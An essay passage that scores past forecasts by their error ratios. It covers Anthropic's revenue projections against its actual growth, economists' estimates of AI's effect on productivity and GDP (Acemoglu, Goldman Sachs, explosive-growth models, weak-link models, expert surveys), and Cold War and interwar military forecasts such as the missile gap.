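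Incentives are harder to blame for the errors. Anthropic was raising large sums from investors throughout this period, so it had good reason to forecast high. It may have wanted targets it was sure to beat, but a private company that forecasts a quarter of its eventual revenue risks selling its shares too cheaply and buying too little computing capacity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, correctly expected the company to overtake OpenAI in revenue, although the company's forecasts of how much revenue it would have by then were far too low. In December 2025, Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). By August 2026, Anthropic's reported run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion (Axios, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026).

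Anthropic is also an extreme case, and people write about its forecasts because it grew so fast. You and Bye note that every other dedicated model developer except OpenAI had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Some of those companies may have forecast far too much revenue. Part of Anthropic's growth also came at OpenAI's expense, which is one reason Cotra's forecast for the companies combined has been more accurate than Anthropic's forecast for itself.

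### Planned tenfold growth and reported eightyfold growth

In May 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "on an annualized basis". The plan therefore seems to have been eight times too low. The headline of the article that reported this, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), describes the growth as taking three months, which would have raised the company's run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion by the end of March.

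An annualized rate is what growth would be over a full year if it continued at the same pace. The growth in one quarter is therefore the fourth root of the annual figure. Tenfold annual growth means 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, and 80-fold means 3.0-fold. The quarter's growth exceeded the plan by a factor of

(80/10)^(1/4) ≈ 1.7

This is a log error of 0.23, while the ratio of 80 to 10 would give 0.9. A threefold rise also fits the company's announcements, since it would take the run rate from $9 billion to $27 billion, and the run rate passed $30 billion in early April.

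| | At tenfold a year | At 80-fold a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first quarter | 1.8-fold | 3.0-fold | About threefold |
| Run rate at the end of March | $16 billion | $27 billion | Nearly $30 billion |
| Run rate at the end of October | $61 billion | $347 billion | $81 billion |

By the end of October, revenue was about a third higher than implied by the plan that Amodei had described in May as badly wrong. The first quarter's growth had made the plan look too low, but projecting that growth forward would have been much less accurate, giving a figure more than four times too high.

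It is unclear how Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth relates to its other forecasts. The best case from October 2025 implied less than threefold growth in 2026, and the later sales forecast implied fourfold growth. Anthropic may have prepared its computing capacity for more growth than it was willing to promise investors, or Amodei may have been speaking loosely. If the tenfold plan existed before the year began, the company's internal expectations were much more accurate than the forecasts that reached the press.

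Even an error of 1.7 in one quarter caused practical problems. Amodei blamed it for Anthropic's shortage of computing power, and customers complained about tight usage limits. The company eventually rented an entire data center, with 220,000 specialized chips, from a company run by its rival Elon Musk.

### Slower growth and differences in accounting

Anthropic's growth has slowed since the spring. Revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion. The third-quarter pace equals about 4.6-fold growth a year, less than half the tenfold annual rate in Amodei's plan.

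*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, disappointment with some of Anthropic's models and possibly a seasonal dip. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that the run rate rose by about 14% in October, but one month is too short to establish a trend. Anthropic warned investors that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

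The run rate exaggerates short-term changes, so one busy month can raise it considerably. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Annualizing all of the third quarter's revenue gives about $68 billion, compared with the $81 billion run rate reported for the end of October. Even the lower figure is more than three times the October 2025 base case.

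Comparisons between companies are less reliable. When customers buy access to models through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the whole payment. You and Bye point out that this makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. Nobody can therefore say exactly when Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic's forecast ratios are unaffected if the company used the same method for its forecasts and results.

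Sometimes the reported outcome is wrong. Wheatley reports that in October 2026 the Financial Times cut its figure for OpenAI's run rate from $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation, and that technology shares fell. The original figure was too high by a factor of 1.36, and the AI Digest survey's baseline had been too low by almost exactly the same factor. A forecast that appears to miss by a third may therefore be correct, because the figure it is compared with can be off by that much.

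### Spending on computing capacity

AI companies also reveal what they expect by how much computing capacity they commit to buy. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year from October 2026, which is more than its revenue run rate that month.

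Revenue would need to grow by only about 13% a year to match those payments on average, but that would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Keeping that ratio would require average revenue of about $220 billion a year, 2.7 times the October run rate. The contracts therefore make sense only if the company expects much more growth.

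Tully lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. When Anthropic's forecasts were too low, it had to limit customers' use and rent extra machines in a hurry. If they are now too high by a factor of three, it could owe more for computing than it earns. An overestimate would do much more damage than an underestimate of the same size, so the company has good reason to forecast cautiously even after several years of forecasting too low.

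### How many errors reached a factor of ten

Only the bets on ChatGPT's first week were wrong by a factor of ten. Anthropic's base case for 2026 and the 2022 forecast for MATH were both about four times too low. The next largest error was the overestimate of public concern about technology. Most of the other forecasts were within a factor of two.

The short horizons account for much of this. An error that grew as quickly as the one in Anthropic's base case would reach a factor of ten in about 20 months. Companies update their forecasts more often than that, so few forecasts stay in use long enough to be that wrong. People who have to plan power stations or chip factories years ahead cannot revise their forecasts so easily.

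In 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had optimistically projected $85 billion of combined revenue for 2027. Their combined run rate was about $131 billion in October 2026, so their 2027 revenue will be at least 1.5 times the forecast unless revenue falls. To reach ten times the forecast, they would have to earn $850 billion in 2027, about six and a half times their October run rate. That is possible, since their revenue is still well under 1% of the world economy, but it would require faster growth than they achieved in 2025 and a reversal of Anthropic's recent slowdown.

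## Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary much more than forecasts of a company's revenue, and are harder to check, since anyone can compare a revenue forecast with the company's accounts. One well-known estimate is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over a decade, while in some economic models the world economy could grow nearly fourteenfold in the same time.

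### From revenue to output

Suppose an accountant pays $200 a month for an AI tool that saves ten hours of work, worth $50 an hour. The AI company's revenue is $200, but the tool is worth $500 to the accountant. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces for final use. If the accountant spends the ten hours on tax returns for new clients, who pay $500, GDP rises by $500. The $200 fee isn't added to that, because it is part of the cost of preparing the returns. If the accountant goes home early instead, GDP doesn't rise.

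A forecaster could predict AI companies' sales exactly and still be badly wrong about AI's effect on economic output. Free products make sales a less reliable guide, since they bring in no revenue from people who may value them highly. Forecasters also have to estimate how the economy would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe even afterwards.

### Earlier forecasts of impact

In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automated machines would need less and less human labor, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income because jobs would no longer provide one. Unemployment then fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

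The memorandum was right that machines would take over much work, but it greatly underestimated how much new work people would find. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, cites research showing that 60% of American workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. New tasks roughly made up for automated ones until about 1980. Since then, automation has displaced workers faster than new tasks have appeared, so the memorandum's worry seems more plausible now than it did in 1969.

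The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He was describing the present, but anyone who treated the remark as a forecast would have been wrong within about ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that information technology added about 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in the late 1990s. TFP is output per combined unit of labor and capital, the usual measure of technology's effect on an economy.

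Paul Krugman, another economist, predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. His forecast was almost certainly too low, but it has no forecast ratio because nobody has measured the fax machine's effect. Productivity figures support his forecast more than one might expect. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, while smartphones and online shopping spread, compared with 2.2% a year since 1947.

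These three cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated a technology's impact. Hatzius and colleagues find that the electric motor and the personal computer each raised growth in output per hour by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to 16%. They date the start of each boom to about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted the technology.

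### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the total:

gain in TFP = share of GDP from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI made 5% of the economy's work 14% cheaper, total factor productivity would rise by 0.7%. Acemoglu's estimate is about that size, and Karger and colleagues report it as roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. The estimate is small because Acemoglu judges that most tasks exposed to AI are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

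Other economists have made similar calculations with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices, estimate 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, or 5% to 14% over a decade.

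*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how far a single input can move the result. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Extending that trend to the middle of the next decade-long period makes workers 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. The calculation then multiplies this by the share of tasks that AI can automate and by labor's share of costs:

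19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

This is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure. With the same shares of tasks and costs, Acemoglu's 0.7% would imply an average saving of about 6% across all exposed tasks, including those that companies don't automate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much companies will save on tasks that AI can already help with.

The 20% is too high partly because the calculation treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% cost saving. A cost saving can't exceed 100%, and a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the time on each task. Using 64% would reduce the result to about 7%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's. Assuming that AI gets no better than the models used in the experiments would give about 5%, or seven times his result. The remaining gap closes only if companies save far less in practice than people do in experiments,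 or use AI on far fewer tasks. Both are likely to some extent, since participants in an experiment are given the tool and a suitable task.

Critics object more strongly to what Acemoglu leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but omits the most important ways AI could affect it, chiefly through research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if AI merely let more fields use large amounts of computing to make discoveries. AI could also create new tasks for people, as earlier technologies did. Acemoglu doesn't rule this out, but says of those tasks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet". That is a fair reason not to put a number on them, but without them the estimate covers only today's uses of AI.

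### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Hatzius and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI could raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. They used task lists for more than 900 American occupations and judged that AI could take over about a quarter of current work in the United States and 18% worldwide. They assumed that AI would fully displace about 7% of American workers, that most of those displaced would find jobs that were only slightly less productive, and that most other workers would get more done.

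Under these assumptions, AI raises American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, about as much as the electric motor or the personal computer did. The boost would be 0.3 points if AI could do only much easier tasks, such as skimming an article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it could do much harder ones, such as analyzing the cost of medical care across all American hospitals. Spreading the gains over 20 years instead of ten would halve the annual boost.

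The ten-year period in the 7% forecast starts only once about half of businesses have adopted AI, which people who quote the figure usually omit. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Goldman Sachs' estimate that AI would add 1.4 points a year to global productivity growth, which would compound to about 15% in a decade. Hatzius and colleagues were so uncertain that they left AI out of the bank's main economic forecasts. The bank's later article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, still estimates that AI could automate about a quarter of work in rich countries. But it forecasts that AI will add only 0.4 points to American growth by 2034, presumably because adoption will still be incomplete.

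The table converts the forecasts into gains after ten years. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, since some are for TFP and others for GDP, and some are for the United States and others for the world.

| Forecast | As published | AI's contribution after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP growth a year | 5% to 14% |
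| Hatzius and colleagues | 7% of world output | 7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% | 20% |
| Explosive growth | World output grows at least 30% a year | More than 900% |

The last row assumes that the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year. With explosive growth, AI's contribution would be more than a thousand times as large as Acemoglu estimates, but the whole economy would be only about ten times as large as his estimate implies. Someone planning a power grid cares about the size of the economy, so the tenfold difference is the relevant one for that purpose.

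### Explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output at least 30% higher than in any previous year. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply output by 13.8. They argue that standard economic models predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labor in most or all tasks, because companies can use their profits to build more AI workers but can't build more people.

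One of their models is

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital, meaning machines and computers. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns because new ideas get harder to find. Their best estimate is that a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises A by about 0.32%. Growth feeds on itself if β plus 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.68.

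In an ordinary economy β is about 0.3, because more machines are of limited use without more workers to run them. The sum is then 0.62, and growth doesn't explode. If AI could do everything workers do, β would be about 1 and the sum 1.32. If it could do exactly half, and the remaining human work mattered no more than before, β would rise to 0.65 and the sum to 0.97, just below the threshold. Forecasters who disagree slightly about how much labor AI can replace can therefore get either modest growth or an explosion from the same model.

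Erdil and Besiroglu also show that rapid growth doesn't require any new ideas, only cheap enough AI workers. Ignoring wear and tear on the machines, their condition for 30% growth can be rearranged as

g = 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

In one model of AI's effect on the economy, the growth rate depends on the share of output that people save and invest, and on the cost of enough AI to do one worker's job. The model uses a cost of about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At a savings rate of 20%, the economy then grows by 30% a year. If the AI costs ten times as much, the economy grows by only 6% a year. Nobody knows the brain's computation to within a factor of ten, or whether AI would need the same amount, so the model can't give a precise growth rate even if its structure is right.

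"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments," by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It warns against much confidence in that estimate because the economic models behind it have never been tested in such conditions. Regulation could slow AI down, and land and energy can't be increased as quickly as computers, but the paper finds most objections of this kind weak because the people who raise them seldom calculate how much growth each obstacle would still allow.

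### Weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since made that calculation for one obstacle. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), treats production as a chain of tasks that are all essential. Even if all but one of the tasks could be done in unlimited quantity, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task.

In the extreme case, every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share s of all work free and instantaneous, and everyone who used to do that work moves to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

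| Share of work that AI makes free | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all work. If AI did that work at no cost, the economy would be only a third larger. Explosive growth would require AI to do nearly all work. Automating the first 90% would multiply output by ten, and going from 90% to 99% would multiply it by ten again, so two forecasters who differ by a few percentage points on the last tasks can differ tenfold on output.

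The history of computing gives some support to this view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American economic growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. A forecaster who had known in 1970 how much cheaper computing would become might well have predicted much faster growth.

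Jones and Tonetti ran their model with two sets of assumptions. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the date only marks where the model stops making sense, but the result shows that weak links delay explosive growth without necessarily preventing it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains won't come until AI has automated the vast majority of these links.

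The historical data behind the model are less reliable than the results suggest. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Their draft is marked as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of their reasoning but predicts that automation will come sooner. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, while the blogger expects at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

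### Surveys of economists and forecasters

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents first forecast how the American economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

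| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Hardly any of the economists expected growth to change much from its 2.4% average over the previous five years, even though they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. If progress was rapid, which they thought 14% likely, they expected GDP in 2050 to be 25% larger than otherwise. Their main reasons for expecting little change were the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips.

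Even assuming AI that could outperform people at most tasks, the economists forecast growth at about a ninth of the rate that counts as explosive. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

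The medians also hide some extreme views. When the researchers pooled the answers, they capped growth at 10% a year to keep outliers from dominating. The AI specialists' 90th percentile reached that cap in the rapid case, and some forecast growth well above it. The medians and capped averages therefore reveal little about how many experts take explosive growth seriously.

The economists expected 61% of adults to be working or looking for work by the start of 2030, down from 62.6% in January 2025. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected that share to fall to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or some 10 million jobs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The two forecasts use different measures, since people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, but Amodei expected a much larger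 and faster change.

### What the statistics show so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in December 2026 that American output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. This 0.8 percentage-point increase is more than ten times the annual effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

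*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI's effect on overall productivity appeared small so far and that the rise in productivity probably reflected developments before generative AI spread. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

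These figures can't yet show which forecast is right. The bureau's first estimate of the annual increase, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the revised one. That revision is about four times Acemoglu's annual effect, so his forecast could be exactly right without the effect being visible in the national statistics. Goldman Sachs also expected small effects today, since it forecast a measurable impact only from 2027. Explosive growth would be unmistakable, but the models predict it only after AI can replace most labor.

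AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on software at 9.6%. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3%, revised up from 3.4% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). But much of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count toward GDP, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the net contribution as more modest.

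Investment is also weak evidence about AI's eventual impact. A data center adds to GDP in the year it is built, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. The telecoms companies that believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days also raised GDP while they were laying cable.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study that Karger and colleagues review found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Mutikani reports that American employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 despite rapid growth in GDP. Weak hiring during rapid growth is what one would expect if AI were replacing workers, but a few months of it could have many other causes.

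### Whether AI revenue could match the world economy in six years

In August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year, You and Bye of Epoch AI calculated that if frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. The arithmetic is roughly right. Six triplings multiply revenue by 729, to $73 trillion. Reaching $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy implied by Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate, would take 6.3 years. If the target were $120 trillion and grew by 5% a year, reaching it would take about six months longer.

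The growth rate matters far more than the target. You and Bye describe how growth might slow as the companies mature, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% or 30% typical of large technology companies. The last row of the table applies each of the first three rates for one year and 25% a year after that.

| Growth from $100 billion a year | Revenue after six years |
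|---|---|
| Triples every year | $73 trillion |
| Doubles every year | $6.4 trillion |
| Grows 50% every year | $1.1 trillion |
| Triples, doubles, grows 50%, then grows 25% a year | $1.8 trillion |

Revenue triples in the first year in both the first and last rows, so next year's revenue can't be used to distinguish them, but their final figures differ by a factor of 41. You and Bye call the six-year figure "not really a reasonable forecast" and offer it to show how fast revenue is growing. They expect that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. They think a slowdown is natural to expect as the easy technical improvements run out and most potential customers sign up, but they admit that growth in 2026 was much faster than this reasoning would have suggested.

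The calculation leaves open how AI revenue translates into GDP, which is another reason not to read it as a forecast of output. Most of what businesses pay for AI is a cost of producing something else, like the accountant's $200 fee, so adding it to GDP would count it twice. Customers also have to pay for AI out of what they earn, so they couldn't spend an amount equal to today's world economy on it unless the economy had grown much larger or they had stopped buying nearly everything else.

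That conflict would appear well before the sixth year. You and Bye note that, if the trend continued, the leading AI companies' revenue would match the annual growth of the world economy in less than four years. The next tripling would have to come from faster economic growth or other industries' sales, and either would be visible in the national accounts by about 2031.

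## Forecasts of strategic effects, from bombers to advanced AI

Economists can check their forecasts against national accounts, but no similar record exists for national power. People who forecast how a technology will affect war or the balance of power between countries have therefore usually predicted something easier to count, such as casualties or missiles. Some of these forecasts were ten or even a hundred times too high, while others that the same agencies made only a few years later were too low. Kott and Perconti reviewed military forecasts, but they scored whether a technology worked, not how much difference it made, so their review can't show which error is more common.

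### The expected bombing of Britain

To estimate the cost of compensating air-raid victims, Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence assumed in 1937 that an enemy would bomb the country for sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War. The forecast was ten times too high, a log error of −1, even when its two-month toll is compared with six years of actual deaths. The committee's assumption implied 300,000 deaths a month, but about 6,700 people died in September 1940, the first month of heavy raids on London.

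Richard Titmuss traces the number in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of British social policy during the war. In 1924 the Air Staff, the air force's planners, calculated from the raids of 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would cause fifty casualties. During the 1930s they kept raising their estimate of how many tons an enemy could drop, and civil servants kept multiplying by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty came from. It rested on very little experience. According to Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates, 25 raids on the County of London killed 594 people in the First World War. The committee expected about a thousand times as many deaths across the country.

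At fifty casualties a ton, 36,000 tons of bombs would kill or injure 1.8 million people. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain during the war, twice as much, but killed a tenth as many people as the committee expected. Each ton therefore killed only about a twentieth of the expected number, so the committee's per-ton estimate was even further off than its total.

New evidence made the estimate of casualties per ton of bombs less accurate. In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and Britain's Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. A few raids on one city in one month are a poor sample, but they were recent and horrifying, and there was little other evidence.

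Forecasts of panic rested on even less evidence. A group of leading psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million cases in the first six months. Titmuss searched thousands of government papers and found little except instinct to support the fear that morale would collapse. Forecasts of damage to houses were much closer. A committee expected a major war to destroy at least 500,000 houses in its first year, and about 220,000 were destroyed in the whole war. One reason may be that people, unlike houses, could take shelter or leave town.

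Titmuss defends the planners because they had a duty to consider the worst that might happen. That is fair, and a worst case should not be scored as if it were a median. But officials also used the multiplier to estimate how many hospital beds and coffins the country would need, and in 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler, so the forecasts may have influenced diplomacy as well.

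### The bomber gap and the missile gap

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies made joint forecasts of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, many of which the government has since declassified. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares these forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies expected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers to refuel other aircraft. In 1954 the agencies had expected it to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it acquired about 70. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped dispel the "bomber gap" by 1958, but by then Americans were worrying about missiles.

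Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States, to enter service in 1960 or 1961. That was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the agencies forecast up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but the actual number that year was four. The upper figure was 125 times too high, a log error of −2.1. AT&T's forecast of mobile subscribers was too low by almost exactly the same factor.

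The agencies made that forecast in something of a panic, and 500 was the top of their range. But in February 1960, after two years to reconsider, they still projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The lower figure was 35 times the actual number.

The American intelligence estimators knew a lot about the missile because they could monitor its test flights, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union was making. In August 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site. According to the CIA history, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defense planners needed some. So they based their estimates on what they thought the Soviet Union would want, including how many missiles it would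 need to destroy American bomber bases.

They also decided that a lack of evidence of deployment didn't mean that nothing had been deployed. The Army's intelligence chief objected, correctly, that this lack of evidence was itself important and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army and Navy thought a program with 200 launchers by mid-1963 was the most realistic, while the CIA's director favored 400 and the Air Force 700. About 110 were in service that October. The Air Force, whose forecast was the furthest off, also had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat because it operated America's ICBMs.

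In September 1961, satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still believed there were about 50. Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, and wait for a better model. Starting from this better count, the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 and were about right. As with internet traffic, most of the earlier error came from not knowing the current figure.

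Some of the overestimates came true later. In June 1961 the US Air Force expected up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. The forecast would have badly misled American generals planning for 1966 but was a good basis for planning for the 1970s.

### Forecasts that were too low

After 1963 the errors changed direction. Each log error in the table is based on the middle of the forecast range, except in the first row, where the forecast is a maximum. The outcome for 1963 is an American estimate from October of that year.

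| Forecast made | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | −2.1 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 | −1.6 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 by mid-1963 | About 110 | 0.0 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 | 0.2 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.4 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 0.3 |
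| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 | 0.2 |

In each of the last four rows, the Soviet Union had more launchers than the highest number the agencies considered likely. By then, even the Air Force's forecast was too low, at 600 to 900 for mid-1970. The errors would probably have been larger if a 1972 arms agreement had not stopped the build-up.

The agencies' forecasts for the next year or two were accurate because satellites now showed launch sites under construction. Their longer forecasts were too low because they assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers. Garthoff finds this reasoning hard to understand, since the United States also wanted missiles mainly for deterrence and had decided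 to build more than 1,000. In 1964 the agencies reused the previous year's range for a date one year later, much as the International Energy Agency later did with its flat projections for solar power.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that American agencies consistently underestimated Soviet strength. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that the previous twenty years showed the reverse, and that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out worse than the estimated worst case. Counting only ICBMs from 1963 onward supports Wohlstetter, but starting in 1955 and including bombers makes the critic's case look much stronger.

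Counting the low forecasts also overstates the evidence for a general bias, because the forecasts were not independent. The agencies issued a new estimate every year, usually by adjusting the last one, and each estimate covered several future dates. One mistaken belief about what Soviet leaders wanted could therefore produce dozens of low forecasts.

Garthoff blames the low forecasts on the assumption about deterrence. Analysts may also have been correcting for the missile gap, since they had predicted hundreds of missiles and found four, which gave them good reason to be careful about predicting hundreds more. The timing fits, but Garthoff offers no direct evidence that embarrassment played a part.

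The next reversal is better documented. Garthoff writes that the low forecasts of the 1960s increased alarm about Soviet forces in the 1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) also describes a growing sense of vulnerability in the United States during that decade's Soviet modernization program. In 1976 the US government let a group of outside critics, Team B, write a competing estimate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The group also saw a relentless military build-up just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending.

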